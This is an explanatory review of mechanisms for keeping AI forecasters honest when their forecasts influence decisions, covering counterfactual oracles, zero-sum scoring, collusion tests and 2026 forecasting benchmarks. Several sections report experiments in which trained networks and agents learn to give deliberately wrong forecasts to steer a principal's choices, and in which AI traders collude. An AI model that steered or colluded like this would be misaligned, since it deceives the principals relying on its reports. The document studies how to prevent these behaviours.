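*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues that choosing between fixed points is itself a decision about the world. In its example, a founder asks an AI oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle gave them. An oracle that picks one is setting the start-up's chance of success for reasons the founder never gave it, and a capable oracle might learn to pick whichever it preferred.

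Bengio and colleagues would have separate software, not the predictor, choose among the fixed points using explicit criteria that people can audit. The newspaper's software could choose 10% because that forecast is accurate and better for the bank. If no fixed point exists, the software can announce the forecast that comes closest to being accurate. But somebody has to decide what counts as better, and the predictor has to describe honestly what each announcement would cause.

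Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead. The range must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of it and acted on that part. The oracle reports the smallest range that meets this condition, so it has no choice over what to report. If the bank has a 30% chance of a run when nobody publishes a forecast, and readers react to ranges in a regular enough way, the answer is 10% to 30%. This leaves out the accurate forecast of 90%. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every fixed point, but for the bank it would span at least 10% to 90%, and readers would learn very little from it. Ranges are also hard to reward with a proper score, so the oracle needs some other reason to estimate people's reactions honestly.

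### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read what it wrote. Occasionally, in a random event called an erasure, an automated system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Nobody can react to an erased answer, so under a strictly proper score the oracle does best by honestly predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

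If the bank has a 30% chance of a run without a forecast, the counterfactual oracle forecasts 30%. When people read this, the probability falls to about 25%, so the published forecast is slightly too high. But the oracle has no incentive to frighten depositors.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 if nobody had read the prediction therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. Only a public prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate. During training, the network's error fell to zero on erased predictions, which nobody read, but not on predictions people read. Once the network had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody read its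 predictions, profits were 30% higher than predicted when people did read them.

Heitzig objects that a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it describes the wrong world, because anyone reading it knows that somebody has. This matters more for an investor who wants to know what a share will be worth after the forecast is public than for someone asking for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they hope to make the answer false by acting on it. For example, a health ministry has good reason to act on a forecast that there would be many infections if nobody saw it.

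The design has practical limits too. The automated system must be able to check the answer and be secure against manipulation. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, they must test the treatment after an erasure. They also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict how people would react to the second one's answer. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets no feedback on the other 99. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the model the oracle uses for planning. Operators then wouldn't have to hide real answers, but the forecasts would depend on that model being right.

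Erasures are especially awkward when the principal uses the forecasts to choose an action, because a principal who can't see them must decide some other way. For example, the water company would sometimes have to replace a main without reading any advice, to check the forecast about replacement. This is a form of random testing and has the same problem with disastrous actions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read the answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers thought to be safe. This restriction makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate people but does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. An oracle asked which company's shares will rise most could make almost any small company the right answer by naming it. The design works best for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

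### What conditional forecasts fix

If a forecast affects the outcome only through a particular decision, the forecaster can avoid the problem by making the forecast conditional on that decision. In the Covid example, the forecaster can predict many cases without social distancing and few cases with it. If policymakers then impose distancing, neither forecast becomes wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome.

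Othman and Sandholm showed that the forecaster can still steer the decision towards predictable actions. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, traffic on Route A is hard to predict, so the forecaster falsely forecasts a terrible jam there. Every driver then takes Route B, where traffic is easier to predict.

Conditional forecasts may still have some influence on the outcomes they describe. Hudson describes a professor who asks for a forecast of how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without specifying what they would order. If the forecast for a restaurant is poor, the professor may order something cheap there and enjoy lunch less. Forecasting each dish separately would remove this effect but require many more forecasts.

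The problem is harder to avoid when the public can see the forecasts. Suppose a government uses a decision market to help it choose whether to guarantee a bank's deposits. If the market shows a high chance of a run without a guarantee, depositors may withdraw their money before the government decides. The price then affects the outcome directly, as well as through the government's decision. Voters, investors and companies can also react to prices, unlike a water main, and futarchy would forecast the welfare of a nation made up of them.

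Boeken and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to stop paying for predictability. In the quadratic score, the forecaster gains from a smaller q(1 − q), the term that measures how unpredictable the outcome is. If the principal can observe n cases under the same forecast r, and the event happens in a fraction m of them, it can charge the forecaster

(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

On average this equals (q − r)², so the forecaster loses money only for being inaccurate. In the simple example, announcing 0 costs 4 cents and announcing 0.4 costs nothing. The method requires at least two comparable cases for each action the principal takes, so it would suit a bank that makes thousands of loans better than a country holding one election. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one fixed point to another, or to be honest about an action that nobody takes.

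### Do trained models learn to steer?

Hudson tested whether small neural networks learn to influence decisions when training rewards them for it. A network predicted the probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated principal usually chose actions with good forecasts. Training improved the network's score on the chosen action, accounting for how changes to the forecasts would change the choice.

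The network became very accurate about the actions the principal chose. But its average accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because training pushed the network to steer the principal away from actions it forecast poorly, which reduced its incentive to correct those forecasts.

In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to steer and trained them further without counting their influence on the choice, much as if they were predicting historical events. This reduced steering, as did zero-sum scoring, which rewards each forecaster according to how much better it does than the others.

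The first experiment shows that networks can learn to influence outcomes, but because Hudson deliberately rewarded influence, it doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. Even a language model trained only on past events might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions without reasoning about its own influence. For example, it might learn that a certain AI system's forecasts usually come true, and then predict whatever that system would forecast.

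Language models' predictions about themselves provide some indirect evidence, since the forecaster also produces the outcome. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things like give in to pushback or misuse a tool, and compared the answers with the models' actual behaviour. The correlation was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so developers who train a model to predict its own behaviour should measure that behaviour again afterwards. The change isn't evidence of steering, because further training can change a model's behaviour for many reasons.

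## Does competition between AI forecasters keep them honest?

With a single forecaster, no symmetric score can guarantee that a principal who follows the max rule gets both the best action and an honest forecast of it. Hudson showed that two forecasters are enough if they know the same things and the principal rewards each of them for beating the other.

Under zero-sum scoring, the principal takes an action, observes the outcome and gives each forecaster an ordinary accuracy score for its forecast about that action. If there are n forecasters with scores s₁ to sₙ, forecaster 1 receives

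s₁ − (s₂ + … + sₙ)/(n − 1)

and the payments always add up to zero. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, trace essentially the same payment to work by Kilgour and Gerchak in 2004, whose forecasting contest financed itself. Hudson found that it also removes the motive for steering. An action with a predictable outcome raises every well-informed forecaster's score by the same amount, so nobody gets ahead by bringing it about.

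### Why steering stops paying

In Othman and Sandholm's example, action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic score, a lone forecaster gained 0.131 by reporting only 20% for action 1, which made the principal take action 2.

Now add an honest rival who knows the same probabilities, and suppose the principal believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. Hudson calls this rule optimistic. The rival still puts action 1 at 50%, so the principal takes action 1 despite the lie. The liar's average score is

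0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8 = −0.916

and the rival's is −0.693. The liar therefore expects a payment of −0.223, when honesty would have earned zero. Exaggerating action 2 doesn't work either. A report of 51% would get action 2 chosen, but the rival's forecast of 25% would be more accurate, and the liar would lose 0.141 on average.

If both forecasters report 20% for action 1, the principal takes action 2 and each forecaster expects a payoff of zero. But either could switch to an honest report, get action 1 chosen and win 0.223 from the other. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report.

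Hudson's proof generalises this. In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a score of zero. If the forecasters make a bad action look best, at least one of them can report honestly about it without changing the decision, because the principal still believes another's more optimistic forecast. If they all understate the best action, any one of them can report honestly and get it chosen. In both cases the honest forecaster expects a score above zero, so neither case can be an equilibrium.

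Competition matters because of cases like Hudson's intensive care example, in which a certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying with ordinary treatment and a 20% chance with extra care. A lone forecaster scores better if the hospital withholds the extra care, because the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of death is 90% than when it is 20%. It therefore does best by falsely forecasting that extra care would raise the chance of death, say to 95%. If it has an honest rival, the optimistic rule gives the patient extra care anyway, and the dishonest forecaster loses 56 cents on average under the quadratic score.

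### What Hudson's theorems cover

If the principal uses the optimistic rule and there are two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and every forecaster reports honestly about it. The principal only has to rank the forecasts, not measure its own utility.

Consulting two forecasters would not be enough to keep them honest. If the principal rewarded each with its own logarithmic score, both could understate action 1 and average −0.562. If one of them stopped understating it, the principal would choose action 1 and that forecaster would average −0.693, so neither would have an incentive to stop. Hudson proves that a symmetric scoring rule that works whatever the principal's preferences are must be zero-sum, apart from an optional term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson concludes that these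 incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

Forecasts about actions the principal does not take can still be wrong, but competition limits how wrong. Suppose one forecaster puts action 2 at 1% when its true chance is 25%. The rival can report 51%, get action 2 chosen and gain about 0.46, because 51% is the smaller error under the logarithmic score. In this example, the rival could gain in the same way from any forecast for action 2 below about 8%.

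When the forecasters disagree, a principal may find it hard to keep trusting the more favourable forecast, because that means ignoring half of the advice. A principal that maximises expected utility can use the average instead, but Hudson's guarantee then covers only two forecasters. With three, a bad equilibrium is possible. Suppose a water company can replace a main, with an 80% chance of success, or reline it, with a 65% chance, but all three forecasters put replacement at 10% and relining at 65%. Even if one of them switches to 100% for replacement and 0% for relining, the averages become 40% and about 43%, so the company still relines the main and no forecaster can correct the decision alone.

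Two of the three forecasters could together get the company to replace the main. If both report 80% for replacement and 50% for relining, the averages are about 57% and 55%, so the company replaces the main and the third forecaster's error lowers its score. The guarantee therefore holds for larger groups if forecasters can form coalitions. It also holds if the principal picks one forecaster at random and follows its advice. Hudson sees little reason to use more than two forecasters, since none of the other results depends on having more.

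Zero-sum scoring also makes random testing safer. The weighted payments of Chen and colleagues require every action, however terrible, to have some chance of being chosen. With competing forecasters, an optimistic principal can choose at random among only those actions it would accept if it knew the truth. Under mild conditions on how the chances respond to the forecasts, in every equilibrium the forecasters report honestly on all those actions and the principal never chooses any others. The water company could sometimes reline a main without ever having to leave one to burst. It also wouldn't need to multiply payments by 40, because each forecaster's expected payment is zero for every action that might be chosen.

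A principal with many options can split them into two halves, ask for forecasts of what would follow from continuing the search in each half, and discard the worse half. Repeating this ten times narrows 1,024 options to one. A capable model could shorten the search further by first predicting which option would win, so that the principal only has to compare that option with the rest as a group. Needing so few comparisons makes it more practical to specify actions in detail, which leaves a forecast less room to influence how the principal carries them out.

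Hudson's post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* extends the idea to forecasts that the public reads. One forecaster makes an announcement, and a second then submits a sealed forecast. In the bank example, where announcing that a run was certain led to a run 94.6% of the time, a sealed forecast of 94.6% would beat that announcement by about 0.3 cents on average. Hudson proves that if any fixed point exists (a forecast that is still accurate once announced), the announcement in equilibrium will be one. But the forecasters gain nothing by choosing one fixed point over another, so the newspaper might still announce an accurate 90% when an accurate 10% would have kept the bank safe.

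### What happened in training

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in the simulation where small neural networks had learned to steer a principal's choice among eight actions. A randomly generated network set each outcome's true probability based on the action and eight variables describing the situation. The principal's preferences were also random.

There were two zero-sum versions. In one, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself. The copy made identical forecasts, so the payment was always zero. But each training step treated the copy's forecast as fixed, so the network still learned which change to its own forecast would have beaten the copy. In the other version, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, produced two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

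With either zero-sum version, accuracy improved for the chosen action and across all actions, and the principal's utility kept rising instead of levelling off. The differences from training without competition were statistically significant. When Hudson retrained networks that had already learned to steer, the dropout version reduced steering faster and further than training that ignored the forecasts' influence. The frozen-copy version was about as effective as ignoring the influence, as expected, because the two methods change the network in nearly the same way.

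The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, changed the scoring rule, used more than two forecasters or trained the network on historical data first. They also held when the principal considered only actions of above-median value. But the forecasters in these experiments were all versions of one network, so the experiments provide little evidence about rivals with different knowledge or goals. Hudson doubts that larger experiments with current models would reveal much about more goal-directed models.

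### When the forecasters know different things

The guarantee depends on every forecaster knowing the true probabilities. Suppose the rival in the two-action example knows nothing and always reports 50%. Its average score is −0.693 whichever action the principal takes. The informed forecaster ties with it on action 1 but beats it by 0.131 on action 2. If the principal averages the forecasts, the informed forecaster can report 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2, which brings the averages to 35% and 37.5%. The principal then takes action 2, the worse action, and the forecaster gains as much as it would have with no rival.

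The optimistic rule has a different weakness when forecasters sincerely disagree. It uses the most optimistic forecast for each action, so it tends to choose actions that a forecaster has overestimated.

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when each forecaster has private information, and now doubts that one exists. One difficulty is a form of decision selection bias, which arises because the principal's choice of action depends on what the other forecasters know. Hudson conjectures that if forecasters start with the same assumptions and repeatedly announce their forecasts, some rule could make them converge on what they would believe if they pooled all their information. However, a forecaster might mislead the others early on and profit from their mistakes later.

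If the principal can measure its utility, it can avoid this problem by having one expert recommend an action and another forecast the result, since neither payment depends on the experts having the same information.

Similar models may come close enough to Hudson's assumption. If two models are about equally capable, neither can easily tell where it has the advantage, and a wrong guess would lower its reward, which discourages steering. But similar models also tend to make the same mistakes, as Spiro found with GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. When two forecasters share an error, both receive zero, and the competition gives neither a reason to find it.

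Using two copies of one model solves the problem of different knowledge, but the incentive to be honest then depends on how the model reasons. Under causal decision theory, a copy treats the other's report as fixed and tries to beat it. Under evidential decision theory, it expects the other copy to make the same report it does, so it expects a score of zero whether it lies or not and has no incentive to do either. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that models reason causally and continue to do so.

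### When the forecasters cooperate

Forecasters who can share their winnings may gain by hiding their disagreements. Suppose three forecasters are paid under the quadratic score, and one believes a project has a 20% chance of success while another believes it has an 80% chance. If these two both report 50%, together they receive 9 cents more than if they had reported honestly, whether or not the project succeeds, and the third forecaster pays for it. Chun and Shachter prove that zero-sum payments based on any of the common scoring rules guarantee this kind of profit to every coalition whose members disagree, unless the coalition includes all the forecasters. A middleman could collect the reports, submit the same number for everyone and keep the difference. An optimistic principal might then reject an action that one forecaster had good reason to recommend.

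Other payment rules can prevent this in ordinary forecasting, where no decision depends on the reports. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) presents rules that reward honest reporting and under which no coalition can be certain to profit by colluding. A coalition's total reward depends only on the average of its reports, and changing the average lowers that reward under at least one outcome. But *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) points out that members can still gain on average by colluding.

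With only two forecasters, whatever one gains the other loses, so they can't make money together by colluding. But if they both want the same decision, lying together costs them nothing. Suppose both prefer relining the water main, and both report 10% for replacement when they believe 80%. The company relines it and both receive zero. Either could have won 49 cents from the other by telling the truth about replacement, so they will keep lying together only if each values the decision at more than that, trusts the other, or fears retaliation in later rounds. Larger payments would make telling the truth more tempting, but to set them, developers would need some idea of how much the models care about the decision.

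### Markets and wagers between language models

Experiments with language models have tested some of these ideas. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) had one model act as a market maker. It answered a question, explained its reasoning and gave a probability. A second copy of the same model, the trader, then wrote the argument it thought would move that probability furthest. The market maker revised its answer, and the two continued until the market maker had given ten answers or its last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of each other.

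Gho and colleagues compared the final answers with the market maker's first answers on five tests of factual, ethical and commonsense judgment. Qwen models improved by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the test. GPT models gained 2.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but lost one point on a test about justice. Across all 16 models, accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test.

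This was hardly a market, because nobody scored the trader for accuracy and its instructions were to move the forecast, even away from the truth. The first answer is also a weak baseline, because a model that reconsidered its answer ten times on its own might improve as well. Gho and colleagues assumed good faith on both sides and did not test deceptive traders.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, used explicit payments. Each model reports a forecast and a stake, and the combined forecast gives more weight to models with larger stakes. If a model stakes w and scores s, it receives

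w(s − b − cw)

where b is a benchmark based only on the other models' forecasts and stakes, and c is a constant. The model's forecast affects only s, so honesty is best whatever the stake. A model that expects to beat the benchmark by A does best by staking A/(2c), and one that expects to do worse should stake nothing. With c at 0.5, for example, a model that expects an advantage of 0.2 should stake 0.2.

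Luo and colleagues gave medical research questions to four copies of one model, but gave only one copy the relevant abstract. The copies had learned to bet heavily when they had the abstract and very little when they didn't. Weighting the copies equally gave 71.7% accuracy, and weighting them by their bets gave 87.0%. A centrally trained system with access to the internals of all four copies reached 87.8%. With eight copies, equal weighting fell to 67.2%, while weighting by bets gave 87.1%.

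The wagers did less well on an artificial forecasting task in which one of 12 copies saw the evidence. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst possible), their combined forecast had an error of 24, compared with 41 for equal weighting and 8 for the centrally trained system. When four different models answered general knowledge questions, the wagers scored 86.8%, slightly below the best single model's 87.2%.

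These experiments show that stakes can help identify which model is well informed. They don't test whether payments keep models honest, because Luo and colleagues froze the forecasts and trained only the stakes. The method also doesn't address the incentives that arise when forecasts guide decisions. With the best stake, a model's expected payment is A²/(4c), where A is its advantage over its rivals, so doubling the advantage quadruples the expected payment. If a principal used the forecasts to choose an action, the model would gain by steering the principal toward whichever action it understood much better than its rivals did.

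### Agents that learn through a decision market

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, a principal used agents' forecasts to choose between two urns, and the agents could learn to lie. The principal wanted an urn of the type with two thirds red balls rather than one third. Each agent privately drew one ball from one of the urns and then revised the previous agent's forecasts. The principal picked the urn with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. It paid agents for improving the forecast, weighting the payments to make honesty optimal.

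With 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents, the final forecasts became almost as accurate as the available information allowed. The principal did about as well as with a single agent that saw every ball. As the number of balls grew, the single agent needed more training to reach a given accuracy, but the group of agents did not.

The principal then switched to always picking the urn with the better forecast, which removed the guarantee of honesty. A lone agent still learned to forecast honestly in most runs, even though lying would have earned it a higher reward. In other runs, an agent that had drawn a red ball learned to understate its forecast for the other urn, so that the principal would pick the urn the agent knew more about. Agents that had drawn a blue ball did not learn to do this. They would have had to understate the forecast by much more, and smaller lies only lowered their reward, so gradual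 training never led them to the larger lie.

When three agents took turns, the first learned to exaggerate the chances of both urns. The other two corrected most of the exaggeration, but the first agent still took most of the reward. The final forecasts and decisions were about as good as with random testing, so competition protected the principal in this case, though not the other agents. The agents were very simple and could improve only in small steps. A model that can reason about its payments might find the profitable lies that these agents missed.

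### Do AI traders collude?

Informed traders can profit together by trading less than they would if they competed. The price then moves less in response to what they know, so they can keep trading at a better price. A principal who relies on the price as a forecast therefore learns less from it.

According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), Dou and colleagues found that trading programs learned to avoid trading aggressively without communicating with each other. Some did so because rivals would punish aggressive trading, and others because they had learned the same bias against it.

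Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed a way to tell these explanations apart. They copy a running market with all its random draws, force one agent in the copy to deviate from its usual behaviour for one period, and check whether its rival responds differently from the rival in the original market. In their trading market, two competing traders would each order 0.71 units for every unit of an asset's value. A cartel that maximised their joint profit would order only 0.53, so the orders would carry about a quarter less of the traders' information.

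Simple learning programs scored 0.86 on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). But when one program traded more aggressively, it made more money and its rival did not react, so nobody was enforcing the cartel. The programs had stopped trading aggressively because random price movements had sometimes made it look unprofitable.

A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 1.18 after training against copies of itself in a market with a lot of background trading. It had learned to place orders equal to the asset value shown in its prompt, whatever its rival did. In a market with less background trading, the same strategy scored 0.05, a result that looks like healthy competition. GPT-5.5, with no special training for the task, traded close to the competitive level in both kinds of market.

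Tran and Yu found enforced collusion in a game where two firms set prices. Simple learning programs answered a rival's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, which made undercutting unprofitable. When Qwen3-0.6B trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts. Pairs of these trained models kept prices high, and in four of nine training runs matching was enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable. Only one of nine language models given only prompts punished price cuts, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

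*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that AI sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could talk to each other. The tendency to collude varied between models, and instructions about oversight or urgency also changed the sellers' behaviour.

A principal who consults competing AI forecasters could keep their reports secret from one another, block other communication and give them no memory of earlier rounds. A forecaster that stopped colluding would then face little risk of retaliation. Secrecy would not help if the forecasters had learned the same bad habit, because they would not be responding to each other. To detect such a habit, the principal could use Tran and Yu's method to test whether a forecaster changes its report when its rival's behaviour or the size of the market changes. If the problem is a habit, the remedy would be to train the forecasters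 differently.

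## What can the forecasters not know, and what can never be settled?

Scoring rules, random testing and competition can at best get forecasters to report what they know, which may be less than the principal needs. Sometimes nobody has the relevant knowledge, as when an AI company must choose between two research projects on controlling models that nobody has built yet. People who do have it may gain by keeping quiet. The engineers who trained a new model may know that it failed a safety test, but they would lose their bonuses if the company delayed the release. The outcome may also come too late for forecasters to be paid for predicting it. If the company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), criminals might misuse them twenty years later. The measured outcome may also differ from what the company values. If the company chooses whichever monitoring system is forecast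 to report fewer incidents, a system that misses most incidents has an advantage.

### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about the news. In September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

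Metaculus also compares professional forecasters with bots directly, in a series called FutureEval. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, professionals still took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the ten best, losing to the professionals by 12.08 points, so a principal who pools AI forecasts needs to know which forecasters to include.

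Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the institute's finding in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had won every quarterly contest by a large margin, which is no longer true. It also argued that AI systems rely on market prices and so overreact when markets do. The second objection matters more for decision mechanisms, because a principal considering a new action usually has no market price to give the forecaster.

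### Testing on past events

Live contests are slow because forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. Developers therefore also test their systems on past events, which lets them repeat a question with different instructions or data. Such a test is valid only if the system has no access to the answer. But a model may have learned the outcome in training, a web page with an old date may contain newer text, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of something that happened later. The choice of questions can also reveal answers if the testers write the questions from articles that report the outcomes.

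Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tried to close these gaps in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They asked AI agents 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026, a date after the models' training data ended. The agents could search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, and live web pages that an AI reviewer had screened without seeing the question or the answer. The reviewer withheld 16% of the pages. When it checked 3,087 pages more carefully, it found that 0.5% had got through despite containing later information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions were written when the outcomes were already visible.

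A forecaster who always answers 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. The best agent's error was about 31% lower, at roughly 0.17. On the 54 questions with a price on Polymarket, the leading agents matched the market, and three did slightly better. But on about a quarter of all questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant 50%. Some trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, some followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, and some applied correct evidence to the wrong case. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) had found similar problems in earlier models. Giving them news articles improved their forecasts on some subjects but worsened them on others, partly because the models put too much weight on rumours and recent events.

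An agent's gain from searching depended mainly on how much it read. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and improved little with search. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and caught up with the leaders.

Training cutoffs are easy to get wrong. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested older models without search on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On recent questions, four Claude models had average squared errors between 0.183 and 0.192. Always giving the overall frequency of "yes" would have produced an error of 0.216. Li and colleagues treated questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as new to the models, but their own list gives three of the four Claude models later training cutoffs, one as late as January 2026. Those three models' training data may have included some of the answers,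 yet they did no better than the fourth.

### Does the skill carry over to new actions?

A decision mechanism needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each action. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models didn't seem to fully understand the conditional questions. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions, but they had no recent measurement.

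AI forecasters' use of historical frequencies is another reason to expect a gap. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes AI's advantage mainly to speed. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another, and AI can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. An action that nobody has tried has no historical frequency, although the forecaster can look for similar actions.

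An AI forecaster's speed might help with causal questions. Correcting for many confounders would take too many separate markets, but an AI forecaster could estimate the outcome with and without the action for every combination of confounders and then average the differences. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company does something like this, but there are no known studies of how well it works. The forecaster would still have to think of the right variables and leave out the wrong ones. For example, if a safety law works by slowing the release of new models, a comparison that holds the pace of releases fixed will show no benefit.

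The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to Civilization, to measure causal forecasting directly. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like, so they can observe the effect the AI was trying to predict. The results may not carry over to real politics, but they could show whether a model distinguishes a causal question from a conditional one.

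Forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast among the forecasters' failures. A single miss at 5% proves little, but Astral Codex Ten also reports that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Telling a model to assume rapid progress doesn't solve the problem because, according to the institute's researchers, the model just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what rapid progress would lead to.

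### Judging safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose between AI safety research proposals as well as experienced researchers can. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions. Afterwards, it was 68%, counting only judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 comparisons with an estimated agreement of 77%.

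The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Almost all the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each score had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the results give no sign that models that are strong in other fields have good judgment in this one.

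The test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Even on these relatively clear comparisons, the researchers disagreed almost a quarter of the time. Some of the knowledge needed to choose well may not exist yet. If so, a market could only pool weak opinions, however much it paid for accuracy.

### Paying for information without rewarding half-truths

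A market gives people a reason to use private knowledge only if trading on it pays better than keeping quiet. The engineers who know about the failed safety test could bet that the new model will cause a serious incident, but they won't if their bonuses are worth more than the winnings. Even traders with no such stake can leave information out of the price, as in the coin market where the morning traders each held a private bit.

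The company could pay for information directly, but this can reward half-truths. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example that fits the company's problem. Suppose it puts the chance of a serious incident at 10%. An outside tester has found a flaw that would, on its own, raise this estimate to 40%. The tester also knows that the engineers have repaired most of the damage, which would bring the estimate down to 20%. The company pays according to how much it expects the information to improve its logarithmic score. If it hears only about the flaw, it expects an improvement of

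0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31

If it also hears about the repair, the same calculation with 20% gives only 0.04, so the tester earns about seven times as much by leaving the repair out. But the half-truth is worse than no information, because when the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 40% scores about 0.05 lower on average than the original 10%.

If the company could wait for the outcome, it could score the tester's advice against what happened. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a recursive information market for cases where the company has to pay based on its own judgment. Information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge it before they see it and don't need to pay afterwards. In an earlier design, the Information Bazaar, an AI agent inspects the offers for the buyer and decides which to buy, but the tester's half-truth could still fool that agent.

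In the recursive version, the agent asks the market for information about whether to buy the tester's report. Another seller can then offer the news about the repair. A second agent decides whether to buy that news, and can ask for more information in the same way, down to a fixed depth. The buyer keeps everything the agents bought.

Keeping a fact that was used to decide which other facts to buy can change the final decision. Suppose a person choosing dinner could learn that legumes are toxic, that rice is unhealthy and that boiling makes legumes safe. If the agent used the fact about boiling only to decide which other facts to buy, and then discarded it, the buyer would choose rice even though boiled legumes were better.

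Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that a buyer who hasn't yet seen the offers should expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that forbids using an offer without paying for it. Their model assumes ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs, update them by the rules of probability and know what the buyer values. It also assumes that the buyer can estimate how reliable a seller's statement is as evidence. The result holds only if the agents forget what they don't buy and can't use purchases as a code. For example, an agent that bought a free leaflet whenever an expensive report was favourable could pass on the report's conclusion without paying for it.

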